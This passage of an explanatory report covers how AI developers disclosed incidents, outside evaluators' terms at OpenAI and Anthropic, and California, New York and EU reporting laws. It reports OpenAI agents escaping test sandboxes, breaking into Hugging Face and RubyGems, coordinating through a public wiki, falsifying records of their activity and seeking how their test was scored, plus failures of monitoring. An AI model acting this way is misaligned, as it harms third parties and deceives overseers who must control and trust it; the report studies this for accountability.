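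OpenAI apparently did not know about the RubyGems attack. When Nightingale's report came out, Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, saw two bad possibilities. Either OpenAI still could not find the attack in its own records, or it knew and had chosen not to contact RubyGems. Four days later, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI's employees had learned of the company's involvement from Nightingale. If they are right, OpenAI had spent seven weeks reviewing its agents' activity without connecting them to an attack that RubyGems had announced in May.

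The company also failed to notice the Hugging Face break-in until 20 July. All the published accounts agree on this, including the Reuters story, whose sources had no obvious reason to protect the company.

The warnings of May and June are harder to classify, because some employees knew about them but the people in charge apparently did not understand their significance. Nothing published so far shows that OpenAI deliberately hid them during its investigation. It revealed them itself within about five weeks of admitting responsibility, and they made the company look worse. A reporter could still ask when senior managers first learned what the team had seen in May, since OpenAI said in August that it was still reviewing how it had handled the early signs.

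It is unclear how much OpenAI knew about the probing on 13 May. The company disclosed part of the activity and told Hugging Face privately about the rest after Wiedermann-Moeller had flagged it. This suggests he found something OpenAI had missed, but OpenAI may also have known the details and considered them too minor for a 37-page report.

A firm duty to disclose could have made the wiki incident public in June, but it would not have helped with RubyGems, because OpenAI would first have needed to discover that its agents were responsible.

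### The sandbox failure in September

On 25 September OpenAI disclosed another containment failure, less than a week after discovering it. A model in training had reached the internet and sent at least 20 questions to another company's chatbot, including one about the capital of France. No harm to anyone was reported. Three weeks earlier, OpenAI had been defending its decision not to announce that agents had taken over a website, so its threshold for telling the public had clearly fallen.

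OpenAI's account was also unflattering. The Straits Times reported that an employee acknowledged an automatic alert within three minutes, but the training run did not stop by itself as it should have. It took more than two hours for someone to stop it by hand.

Readers could compare this with OpenAI's promise in August that, for the most severe alerts, it expected staff to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. OpenAI may not have put the September alert in that category. If it did, staff missed the deadline by at least an hour and a half, less than a month after OpenAI had published the rule. Outsiders could ask whether staff had missed the deadline only because OpenAI had published both the rule and the times.

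This is the best evidence that OpenAI's disclosure practices had improved, but it is only one case, and an easy one. The incident was small, the facts were simple, and outside researchers were already searching for the company's agents. A better test would be an incident that embarrassed OpenAI, affected another organisation and left no public trace.

The company was still working through older incidents. In the same week, it disclosed that its models had disrupted an Australian government website earlier in the year. It also confirmed that the models had accessed information on US government sites, including those of the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

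### Who supplied the facts

Hugging Face's own detection of the break-in mattered most at the start. OpenAI would probably have learned anyway that its agents held stolen Hugging Face credentials, because its staff found them while handling a separate alert. But by then Hugging Face had told the public and the police about the break-in, so OpenAI could not have handled the matter privately. Relying on the victim has limits, though. RubyGems staff noticed the attack on their service immediately and announced it, but could not tell who was behind it.

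Reuters' main contribution was to show that OpenAI had been slow to notice, which the company had left out of its announcement. Reuters relied heavily on anonymous sources, and documents published later confirmed most of what those sources had said about the July break-in. That makes Reuters' unconfirmed claims, such as the reported resistance to a wider review, more credible but doesn't prove them.

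Outside researchers found the wiki messages, identified OpenAI's agents at RubyGems and reported that the May probing went further than OpenAI had described. They had no access to OpenAI's systems and worked from public pages and records. This method only works when agents leave visible traces. It worked especially well on OpenAI's agents because some of them used names such as "OpenAIResearcher". An agent that entered a private company's network under a neutral name would be much harder to find from outside.

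OpenAI supplied most of the facts about its own conduct, including the missed alerts, the monitoring software that was not running and its stated reasons for its decisions. Hugging Face, Reuters and Nightingale could not have established most of these on their own. But until late September, OpenAI usually spoke about an incident only after someone else had revealed it. No law required it to give the Black Hat talk or to publish its report in such detail, and the public would know much less without them. OpenAI probably would not have published as much if Hugging Face had kept quiet about the break-in.

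Sabin reported that in the weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic and Meta also said their models had hacked real systems during tests before release. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September, and Google has acknowledged break-ins too. The timing suggests that OpenAI's admission prompted its rivals to check their records, or made it easier for them to publish what they already knew.

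The number of known incidents is a poor basis for ranking the companies. OpenAI's list is long partly because Nightingale and Reuters looked hard for its agents. A company with a shorter list may have better sandboxes or agents that are harder to trace.

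## Outside evaluators and the terms on which they work

At the end of July 2026, OpenAI invited three outside researchers into its offices to study how its agents had behaved during the Hugging Face break-in. They read records that no reporter could have obtained. In return, OpenAI chose the dates they could study and could remove non-public information from their report. Outside evaluators usually have to strike some bargain like this, because the developer holds both the models and the evidence. Five questions help to judge what the result is worth to everyone else:

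- Who sets the scope? An evaluator can answer every question correctly and still miss the worst problem because it lay outside the brief.
- What does the evaluator see? Charnock and colleagues distinguish access to the model, information about it and time, and an evaluator can have plenty of one and very little of another.
- Who pays? An evaluator that needs the company's money or goodwill has a reason to be gentle.
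- Who can remove text before publication?
- May the evaluator tell readers that something is missing? Otherwise they can't distinguish a complete report from a censored one.

### Six days at OpenAI

Two of the researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, work for METR, and the third, Ryan Greenblatt, is Redwood Research's chief scientist. They set out their terms in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit but invited them back twice in August, first to clear up questions about its data and then, after they pointed out gaps, to give them a fuller set of transcripts. They spent six days there in all.

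OpenAI limited the review to 26 June to 13 July, and almost every transcript the researchers read dated from 7 July or later. This window left out May, when an OpenAI team first saw agents using the internet without permission. The scope also excluded OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs.

OpenAI published its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* on 26 August, the same day the outside researchers published their account. The researchers had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand and did not check its claims, so the two documents support each other only where they overlap. Even there the support is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI wrote that the outside review had informed its analysis.

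Within those limits, the access was generous. The researchers received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also asked OpenAI's staff questions. The three researchers could not read all of this material in the time they had, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. They also knew that the data missed a small part of the relevant activity.

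The day before the first visit began, METR had described a much fuller investigation. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted outsiders to be able to run the models involved, try to reproduce the behaviour, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents, which could take weeks or months. METR accepted that narrower investigations could establish basic facts sooner, and the six days at OpenAI were an investigation of this narrower kind.

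METR took no fee, though it used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for free. That is small compared with the roughly $71 million in commitments METR had raised in the previous six months, according to its *Updates*. METR's dependence on access is more serious, since it can't do this work unless companies let it in. In a footnote, the researchers wrote that they knew they might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders, and that this affected their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, but they stood by their substantive conclusions. The footnote is unusually frank, and it gives readers a reason to look for softness in the tone rather than in the facts.

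OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. It removed some figures and allowed the researchers to quote 30 passages of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. OpenAI also commented on drafts, and the researchers made corrections and changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. METR stated at the top of the report that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to the report's conclusions.

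The resulting 91-page report found that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission, that roughly 700 had joined the attack, and that they mainly wanted to learn how their test was scored. Many news stories had said the agents were trying to steal the answers. Forlini reported the correction the same day. No outsider could have made the correction without reading the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI had no obvious reason to prefer either version.

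A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of the report *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* accused OpenAI of imposing "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking full credit for an independent investigation. The comment criticized only OpenAI and called for the sort of access that the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes, has by law. The reader thought legislators should consider requiring this access after serious incidents if companies would not grant it voluntarily.

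METR said that the exercise set "an excellent precedent" for outside investigations and praised OpenAI for sharing more data when asked. This praise is reasonable, since the researchers reached their own conclusions, but OpenAI decided what those conclusions could cover. How good the precedent is depends on how the next company uses it. Six days of investigation is a lot compared with none, but a developer with a worse incident could cite six days as the norm.

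### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In his September essay, Dario Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. In negotiations, however, Anthropic and OpenAI at first sought strict control over publication and were still doing so on 5 October, according to two people familiar with the talks cited in a Reuters story in The Indian Express, *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

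The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices could carry trade secrets to a rival. One proposal was to have employees watch the evaluators work, and another was to bar evaluators from working inside two companies at once. The fear has some basis, since METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had obtained nothing sensitive. But an employee who wants to tell an evaluator about a danger may say much less with a colleague watching.

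Anthropic replied that Reuters' description did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it already knew controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it kept the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports, only to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions. Neither reply rules out the demands that Reuters' sources described in some of the talks.

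On 15 October Anthropic announced its terms with METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the access that Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encouraged its staff to talk to the METR employees as they would to colleagues working on the same risks.

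Anthropic gave up the right to veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can still require redactions, but only in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the material. This is a considerable improvement on OpenAI's terms in July. If the evaluator can call a redaction unjustified, the company has to consider how the complaint will look before it removes anything. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that METR also promised to describe the limits on its work.

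These terms apply to METR alone. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluator:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | A narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve it |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact and the evaluator can object publicly |
| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

SecureBio is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more freedom afterwards. Until then, if SecureBio's review did not appear, readers would not know whether Anthropic had blocked it or SecureBio had not finished it.

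Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to regulators' practice of stationing examiners permanently inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thought the comparison worked against Anthropic, because large banks get whole teams of examiners and decades of established procedure. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expected METR's staff to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and advised treating their findings as results from a pilot program.

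Krell is right about a complete audit, but a small team can find a lot when its question is narrow. In October, one METR employee and one Redwood employee reported finding several new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents after three weeks of work. The larger flaw in the comparison is that bank examiners work for the government and have a right to enter, whereas Anthropic chose METR and no regulator requires Anthropic to invite it back.

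### The November assessment

On 5 November METR published its findings on how quickly Anthropic is improving its models. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that this work had begun well before the October arrangement for embedded evaluators and was separate from it. The terms of the earlier work were more favourable to Anthropic, which could redact any non-public information.

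METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic gave it test scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, and internal surveys. METR's researchers also conducted about 15 interviews. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive subjects, and Anthropic declined to provide information in a few cases. METR nonetheless called the access unprecedented.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The uncertainty was wide, and METR said it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

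In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the newest internal model made them around 12 times as productive. This was the most dramatic number METR received, and METR gave it very little weight, noting that the employees had answered with little effort and that faster individuals don't necessarily make a faster company. A leak of the poll results would probably have produced a much more frightening headline than METR's report did.

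Mowshowitz observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could still argue that progress had continued at its old pace, apart from a single jump. Including newer internal models raised an earlier company estimate from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times. Outsiders could not have calculated the second figure by testing Anthropic's public models.

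The public can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its general conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. It added a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

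McCandlish accepted this. "We redacted a lot," he wrote, explaining that the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is serious, because if METR is right that faster progress is dangerous, a report that taught competitors how to achieve it could do more harm than good. But the commercial reason would apply even if publication were safe, and readers can't tell which reason explains a given redaction. Anthropic could have given the reason for each redaction without revealing what it had removed.

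METR's redaction statements show how unusual the November report was. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR said the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what it noted in the text. It made almost the same statement about OpenAI in August. A reader can tell from the three statements alone that the November conclusions require much more trust.

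METR also reviewed what Anthropic said publicly about the subject in its August risk report. Anthropic had written that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not believe the pace had doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR compared the public report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

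METR's complaint was that the August report gave too low an impression of what was happening at the time. This criticism does not depend on METR's estimate for October, because a company could truthfully report less than a doubling in August and reach a doubling two months later. It does not establish that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone, but it is the kind of finding that readers can't get from a system card or risk report itself. It came twelve weeks after the risk report, so anyone who relied on the report in the meantime did so without the correction.

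In May, METR (2026) had already reviewed the equivalent section of Anthropic's February risk report and said that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, the way Anthropic framed the questions and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such surveys. METR has published two unwelcome reviews of Anthropic in six months, so it is evidently not under the company's control, even if it depends on Anthropic for access.

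Cotra thought the November findings showed that Anthropic had crossed its threshold for AI-accelerated research. If AI causes 80% of a twofold acceleration, a simple calculation puts the effect of AI alone at about 1.8 times. That is just short of the doubling the threshold requires, but METR's range is far too wide for the calculation to settle the question. McCandlish had promised an update on the threshold when METR's report came out, and five days later Anthropic declared that the threshold had been met. The review may have influenced the timing or wording of that decision, but the published record doesn't prove it.

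### What financial auditors have that AI evaluators lack

The public doesn't see a financial auditor's evidence either, but investors still rely on audited accounts, partly because of the rules that govern auditors. In the United States, a company with publicly traded shares must publish annual accounts audited by an independent accounting firm. Professional standards determine what the auditor must check, and the client can't edit the opinion. If the client withholds important records, the auditor must state an exception or decline to give an opinion, which gives the client a reason not to hide evidence.

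An inspector from a public board can later examine the auditor's working papers, and investors can sue an auditor who was careless. METR's November conclusions have no comparable backing. Researchers have no agreed method for measuring how much AI speeds up AI research, and METR reported that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine the evidence. If another qualified group read the full report and disagreed, the public would have a better idea of how much to trust it. Mowshowitz wants Congress to demand a copy of the report.

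Financial auditing also shows what can happen when auditors depend on their clients for fees. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the following year after it emerged that its accounts had concealed large debts, and Andersen collapsed soon after. In response, Congress left clients paying for their own audits but barred auditors from selling them many other services, gave a committee of the client's board the job of hiring the auditor, and created the board that inspects auditors' work.

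METR avoids the problem of fees, but a developer can still stop working with it. A listed American company that changes its auditor must announce the change within days and disclose any recent disagreements with the former auditor. AI developers could adopt the same rule with little effort. If Anthropic wanted to end METR's access after a critical report, having to publish a notice with METR's reply attached would make that decision much harder.

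A more ambitious remedy is to stop companies from choosing their auditors. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private firms to measure their pollution. For some factories, the researchers arranged for auditors to be assigned at random, paid from a central fund and subject to spot checks. In results published in 2013, these auditors were much less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories polluted less.

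The experiment combined several changes, so it can't show how much random assignment achieved on its own. It would also be hard to copy exactly, because only a few organisations can review a frontier model in depth. A shared fund and an independent body that matched evaluators to companies would be more practical. Reuters reported that experts still doubt evaluators' independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who evaluates them.

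### Levels of assurance and the White House's auditors

An "audit" can mean two days of questions or a year of work inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels so that readers can know how much checking supports a conclusion. The lowest level is a time-limited audit of particular systems. At the highest level, auditors would continuously verify a company's claims, using methods that should work even if the company tried to deceive them.

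Anthropic's three tiers look similar but are based on the evaluator's access and freedom to publish. Charnock and colleagues also classify access, partly because the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. Greater access often brings greater assurance, since an auditor needs to see evidence to verify it. But an evaluator with excellent access may still lack the time to use it or a way to check whether the company's records are complete. In METR's review of OpenAI, for example, the researchers received a fuller set of transcripts only because they had noticed gaps in the earlier one.

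A published level would help readers compare audits, though companies would advertise a high one. Readers would need to remember that the level describes the checking rather than the model, so a high level could mean the auditor is very confident that the model is dangerous.

The distinction will soon matter to more companies. On 3 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. They will also form internal safety teams. The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments that the companies signed with President Trump in September.

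Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls, the procedures they use to enforce their own rules, are due by 31 January 2027. The companies are therefore supposed to hire auditors a month before they know the minimum those auditors will be checking. This can work if the contracts leave room for the standards, but a company could also use the month to lock in a narrow scope. An audit of internal controls can show that staff followed a procedure for assessing danger. That is useful, but it doesn't show that the procedure works.

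Six companies looking for auditors at once may also struggle to find enough qualified ones, especially if they insist that nobody work inside two of them at the same time. Accounting and consulting firms could fill the gap. They know how to check procedures and keep information confidential, but many would have to hire people who can judge whether an AI model was tested well. If the companies publish the terms of the auditors' contracts, readers can judge the accord's auditors by applying the same five questions to those contracts.

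The table compares METR's three engagements with the audit of an American listed company.

| | OpenAI review, July–August | METR staff inside Anthropic, from October | Anthropic assessment, November | Financial audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the scope? | OpenAI set the dates | METR controls its methods and conclusions, but some material is off limits | The parties fixed a few questions, and interviews excluded some sensitive subjects | Law and professional standards |
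| What does the reviewer see? | About 1,300 transcripts, the agents' messages and some staff, over six days | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams see | Internal data and about 15 interviews, over 11 weeks | The records it needs, or it must qualify or withhold its opinion |
| Who pays? | METR's donors, with about $400,000 of free model use from OpenAI | METR's donors; METR takes no payment from companies | METR's donors; METR takes no payment from companies | The client |
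| Who can remove text? | OpenAI, if the material is not public | Anthropic, in narrow categories | Anthropic, if the material is not public | Nobody but the auditor |
| May the reviewer say what is missing? | Yes, in wording agreed with OpenAI | Yes, and it can dispute the redaction | Yes, in general terms | It must disclose important limits on its work |

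## What the law makes companies report, and what governments keep secret

METR could study OpenAI's and Anthropic's models only because the companies agreed, but governments can require disclosure by law. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that make frontier developers disclose safety information. Much of it goes to officials in confidence, including everything the laws require about individual incidents.

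### Three sets of rules

New York rewrote its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act to resemble California's SB 53, so the two laws are now very similar. The EU's AI Act covers far more kinds of AI and has only a few articles on general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how developers can comply with those articles. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show their compliance in some other way.

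The California and New York entries follow the statutes as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | EU, AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Developers of general-purpose models on the EU market, with safety duties for the most powerful (presumed above 10^25 operations) |
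| What they must publish | A safety framework (large developers) and a report with each new model | The same | A summary of training data; under the Code, also summaries of the framework and model reports where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| What goes only to the authority | Critical safety incidents and summaries of risks from internal use | The same, plus a statement of ownership and contacts | Serious incidents, full frameworks and full model reports |
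| What they may redact | Trade secrets and material affecting cybersecurity, public safety or national security | The same | Sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
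| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcement in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Begins on 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |

California requires less detail than the leading companies already publish. A large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how much outsiders were involved, and can do so in its system card. It doesn't have to explain why it chose a threshold or what score would have changed its conclusion, the two explanations that Stein-Perlman and Mowshowitz found missing.

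SB 53 goes further in two other ways. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless it did so in good faith and had reasonable grounds. The law also requires a large developer to follow its own safety framework, though the company can change the framework if it publishes the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

Both states make developers describe and justify each redaction as far as they can without revealing the secret, and keep the unredacted text for five years. These rules would not have covered Anthropic's redactions in METR's November assessment, because they apply only to documents that developers publish to comply with the law.

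Every frontier developer in the two states has to report critical safety incidents, but only those with more than $500 million in revenue can be fined under these laws for failing to do so. The fines are small for companies of that size. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, while Anthropic raised $81 billion from its share sale.

Only California's attorney general can seek fines under SB 53. When Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face break-in, he relied on the state's Unfair Competition Law, a general statute against unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices (Lecher, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). He accused the company of testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misleading the public (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

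### Amendments and federal pressure

New York's legislature first passed a much stricter version of the RAISE Act. It allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and its final, amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment reduced the penalties and postponed the act's start to 2027.

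California's law may change as well. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend by 16 November whether developers should also have to report losses of control (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The legislature had passed its last bills of the session on 31 August (Mondaq, *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*), so any new definition of what developers must report will have to wait for the next session. Newsom also signed two laws in September that set standards for private AI auditors.

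President Trump tried to discourage state AI laws with an executive order in December 2025. According to IAPP, the order's two main tools are Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) calls the order a threat to SB 53. But a president can't repeal a state law by executive order, and Congress has not passed a law overriding either state's act. Both acts already allow the state to let companies follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of its own, if the federal rule is at least as strict.

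### Was the Hugging Face break-in a critical safety incident?

Only one of the two state laws, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 53, was in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. It required OpenAI to report the break-in to California's Office of Emergency Services only if the break-in was one of the four kinds of "critical safety incident" listed in the law.

| What SB 53 counts | What happened in July | Does it fit? |
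|---|---|---|
| Someone gains access to, alters or copies a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) without permission, and someone dies or is injured | No reported injury | No |
| A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm | The right kind of conduct, but far too little damage | Almost certainly not |
| A developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt | No |
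| A model deceives its developer to undermine controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | The agents falsified some records of their activity | Arguably |

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. OpenAI's agents carried out a cyberattack and evaded control, but nothing published about the break-in suggests damage near $1 billion. The more natural reading of the law is that such a risk materialises when the deaths or losses occur, though a lawyer could argue that the risk of a rogue model materialised in July but did little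 harm.

The clause on deception is harder to dismiss because it requires no injury or damage. It excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The exclusion appears only in this clause, and OpenAI designed its evaluation to measure hacking skill, not to see whether models would deceive OpenAI. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore overstated the exclusion when it reported that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

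The remaining question is whether the deception showed "materially increased catastrophic risk", a phrase the law doesn't define. OpenAI could argue that its agents had the narrow goal of getting a better test score and did limited harm. Others could counter by quoting OpenAI's description of the break-in as evidence that capable agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed".

California's officials agreed with OpenAI. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. But he spoke 16 days before OpenAI and METR published their detailed accounts of what the agents had done. The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. That is true, but it doesn't explain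 why the clause on deception did not apply.

Booth (2026) reported in TIME's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the law did not require OpenAI to disclose the incident. He was probably right, though the case is closer than his summary suggests. A single injury is enough to require a report after a loss of control, and deception can count without any injury, but Booth wrote that developers must report an incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The RAISE Act, which he also mentioned, did not apply because it was not yet in force.

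Even a clear duty to report would have changed little for the public. OpenAI realised on 20 July that its agents were responsible and said so publicly the next day. The duty would have required a confidential report to the state by 4 August.

### Would the original New York law have covered it?

Assemblyman Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, wrote on X that the version the legislature passed would have required disclosure of the break-in. He blamed lobbying by OpenAI, Bloomberg and the investment firm a16z for a final version that "allows companies to hide events like this".

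The text supports the first part of his claim. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) reproduces the earlier version, under which a "safety incident" included a model acting on its own without a user's request, or a critical failure of technical controls. The event also had to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", but nobody had to have been hurt. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A break-in at another company by agents that had escaped a test would probably have qualified, in which case OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report it.

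The original act would also have taken effect 90 days after Hochul signed it, so it would have been in force by July. OpenAI might have objected that the law applied only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. That argument would have been weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol than for the other model involved, because OpenAI described only that other model as pre-release.

Bores's word "hide" needs qualifying, because the original act would have stopped companies from keeping incidents from the government but let officials keep them from the public. Developers would have reported to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division, and nothing in the text required either to publish the reports or tell the public about them. Wiener made a claim similar to Bores's to Mission Local about SB 1047, the stricter California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. That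 bill listed much the same incidents, and its reports would also have gone to the state.

The EU Code is probably the strongest basis for arguing that OpenAI already had a duty to report. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days of learning that it was involved, and the Code's examples include cyberattacks. Counting from 20 July, OpenAI had until 25 July. A lawyer could still dispute whether the breach was serious enough, or whether the duty covers a test in the United States that partly used an unreleased model. The argument is much weaker for the wiki that OpenAI's agents used as a message board, because posting on a public site is not obviously a breach. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI reported either event to the European Commission, which receives such reports in confidence.

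### Arguments about the threshold

California's legislature meant SB 53 to be modest. An analysis by a California State Assembly committee called it "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that lawmakers weakened it further after lobbying by the technology industry. This may explain a difference between two of the law's chapters. Under the whistleblower chapter, a theft of model weights is a critical safety incident if it damages property, but under the chapter on what companies must report, it is one only if someone is hurt. An employee can therefore have legal protection for reporting a theft that the employer has no duty to report.

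To report an incident, a company has to investigate it, have lawyers review the account and send corrections as it learns more. A low reporting threshold would multiply that work, and nervous lawyers would report trivial events to be safe. An OpenAI employee told Booth that models had broken out of sandboxes before and that staff always tried to fix the weakness. If every such escape were reportable, a small state office might miss a serious report among the many minor ones. Reports can also describe unfixed weaknesses, so a larger collection of reports would be more useful to hackers.

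Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a think tank, objected that California and New York had set the reporting threshold so high that companies would report "only the most grievous incidents". The government would hear about a disaster with 50 deaths even without a report. Officials need a report most when an event leaves no victims to complain and no public trace, but the threshold mostly excludes such events.

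A high reporting threshold also makes it hard to tell whether a company that reports nothing had nothing to report or failed to comply. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the August hearing, said, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." Dye's model has the same ambiguity, but here the regulator can't tell what a company's silence means either.

The cost argument is weak for break-ins like the one at Hugging Face, because a company has to investigate those anyway. The concern about receiving too many reports is more serious, but other fields handle large numbers of them. NASA's confidential system for reporting aviation safety problems receives around 100,000 reports a year, many of them about near misses, and analysts sort them. The security argument is the strongest of the three, but it applies more to publishing reports than to sending them to a well-protected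 office.

OpenAI has asked California to require AI companies to monitor for conduct that could get past a third party's security and expose that party's confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The wording Engadget quotes would make companies watch for break-ins like the Hugging Face one, but it doesn't mention telling the public.

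### What happens to a report after the government receives it

Public-records laws let anyone ask a government agency for its documents. The agency must release them unless an exemption applies. The most common exemptions include those for trade secrets and security. When one applies, officials normally have to look at the document and release any parts the exemption doesn't cover.

California and New York removed that step for AI incidents by exempting the reports in full. The exemption also covers developers' summaries of the risks of using their own models internally. A journalist who asked California for OpenAI's reports would have no right to see even a redacted page, and could not use the records law to find out whether OpenAI had filed any.

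The California legislature explained in the act that reports might contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason to keep a report confidential while the weakness it describes is unfixed. It is a much weaker reason two years later, when the developer has fixed the weakness and retired the model, but the law sets no date after which old reports become public.

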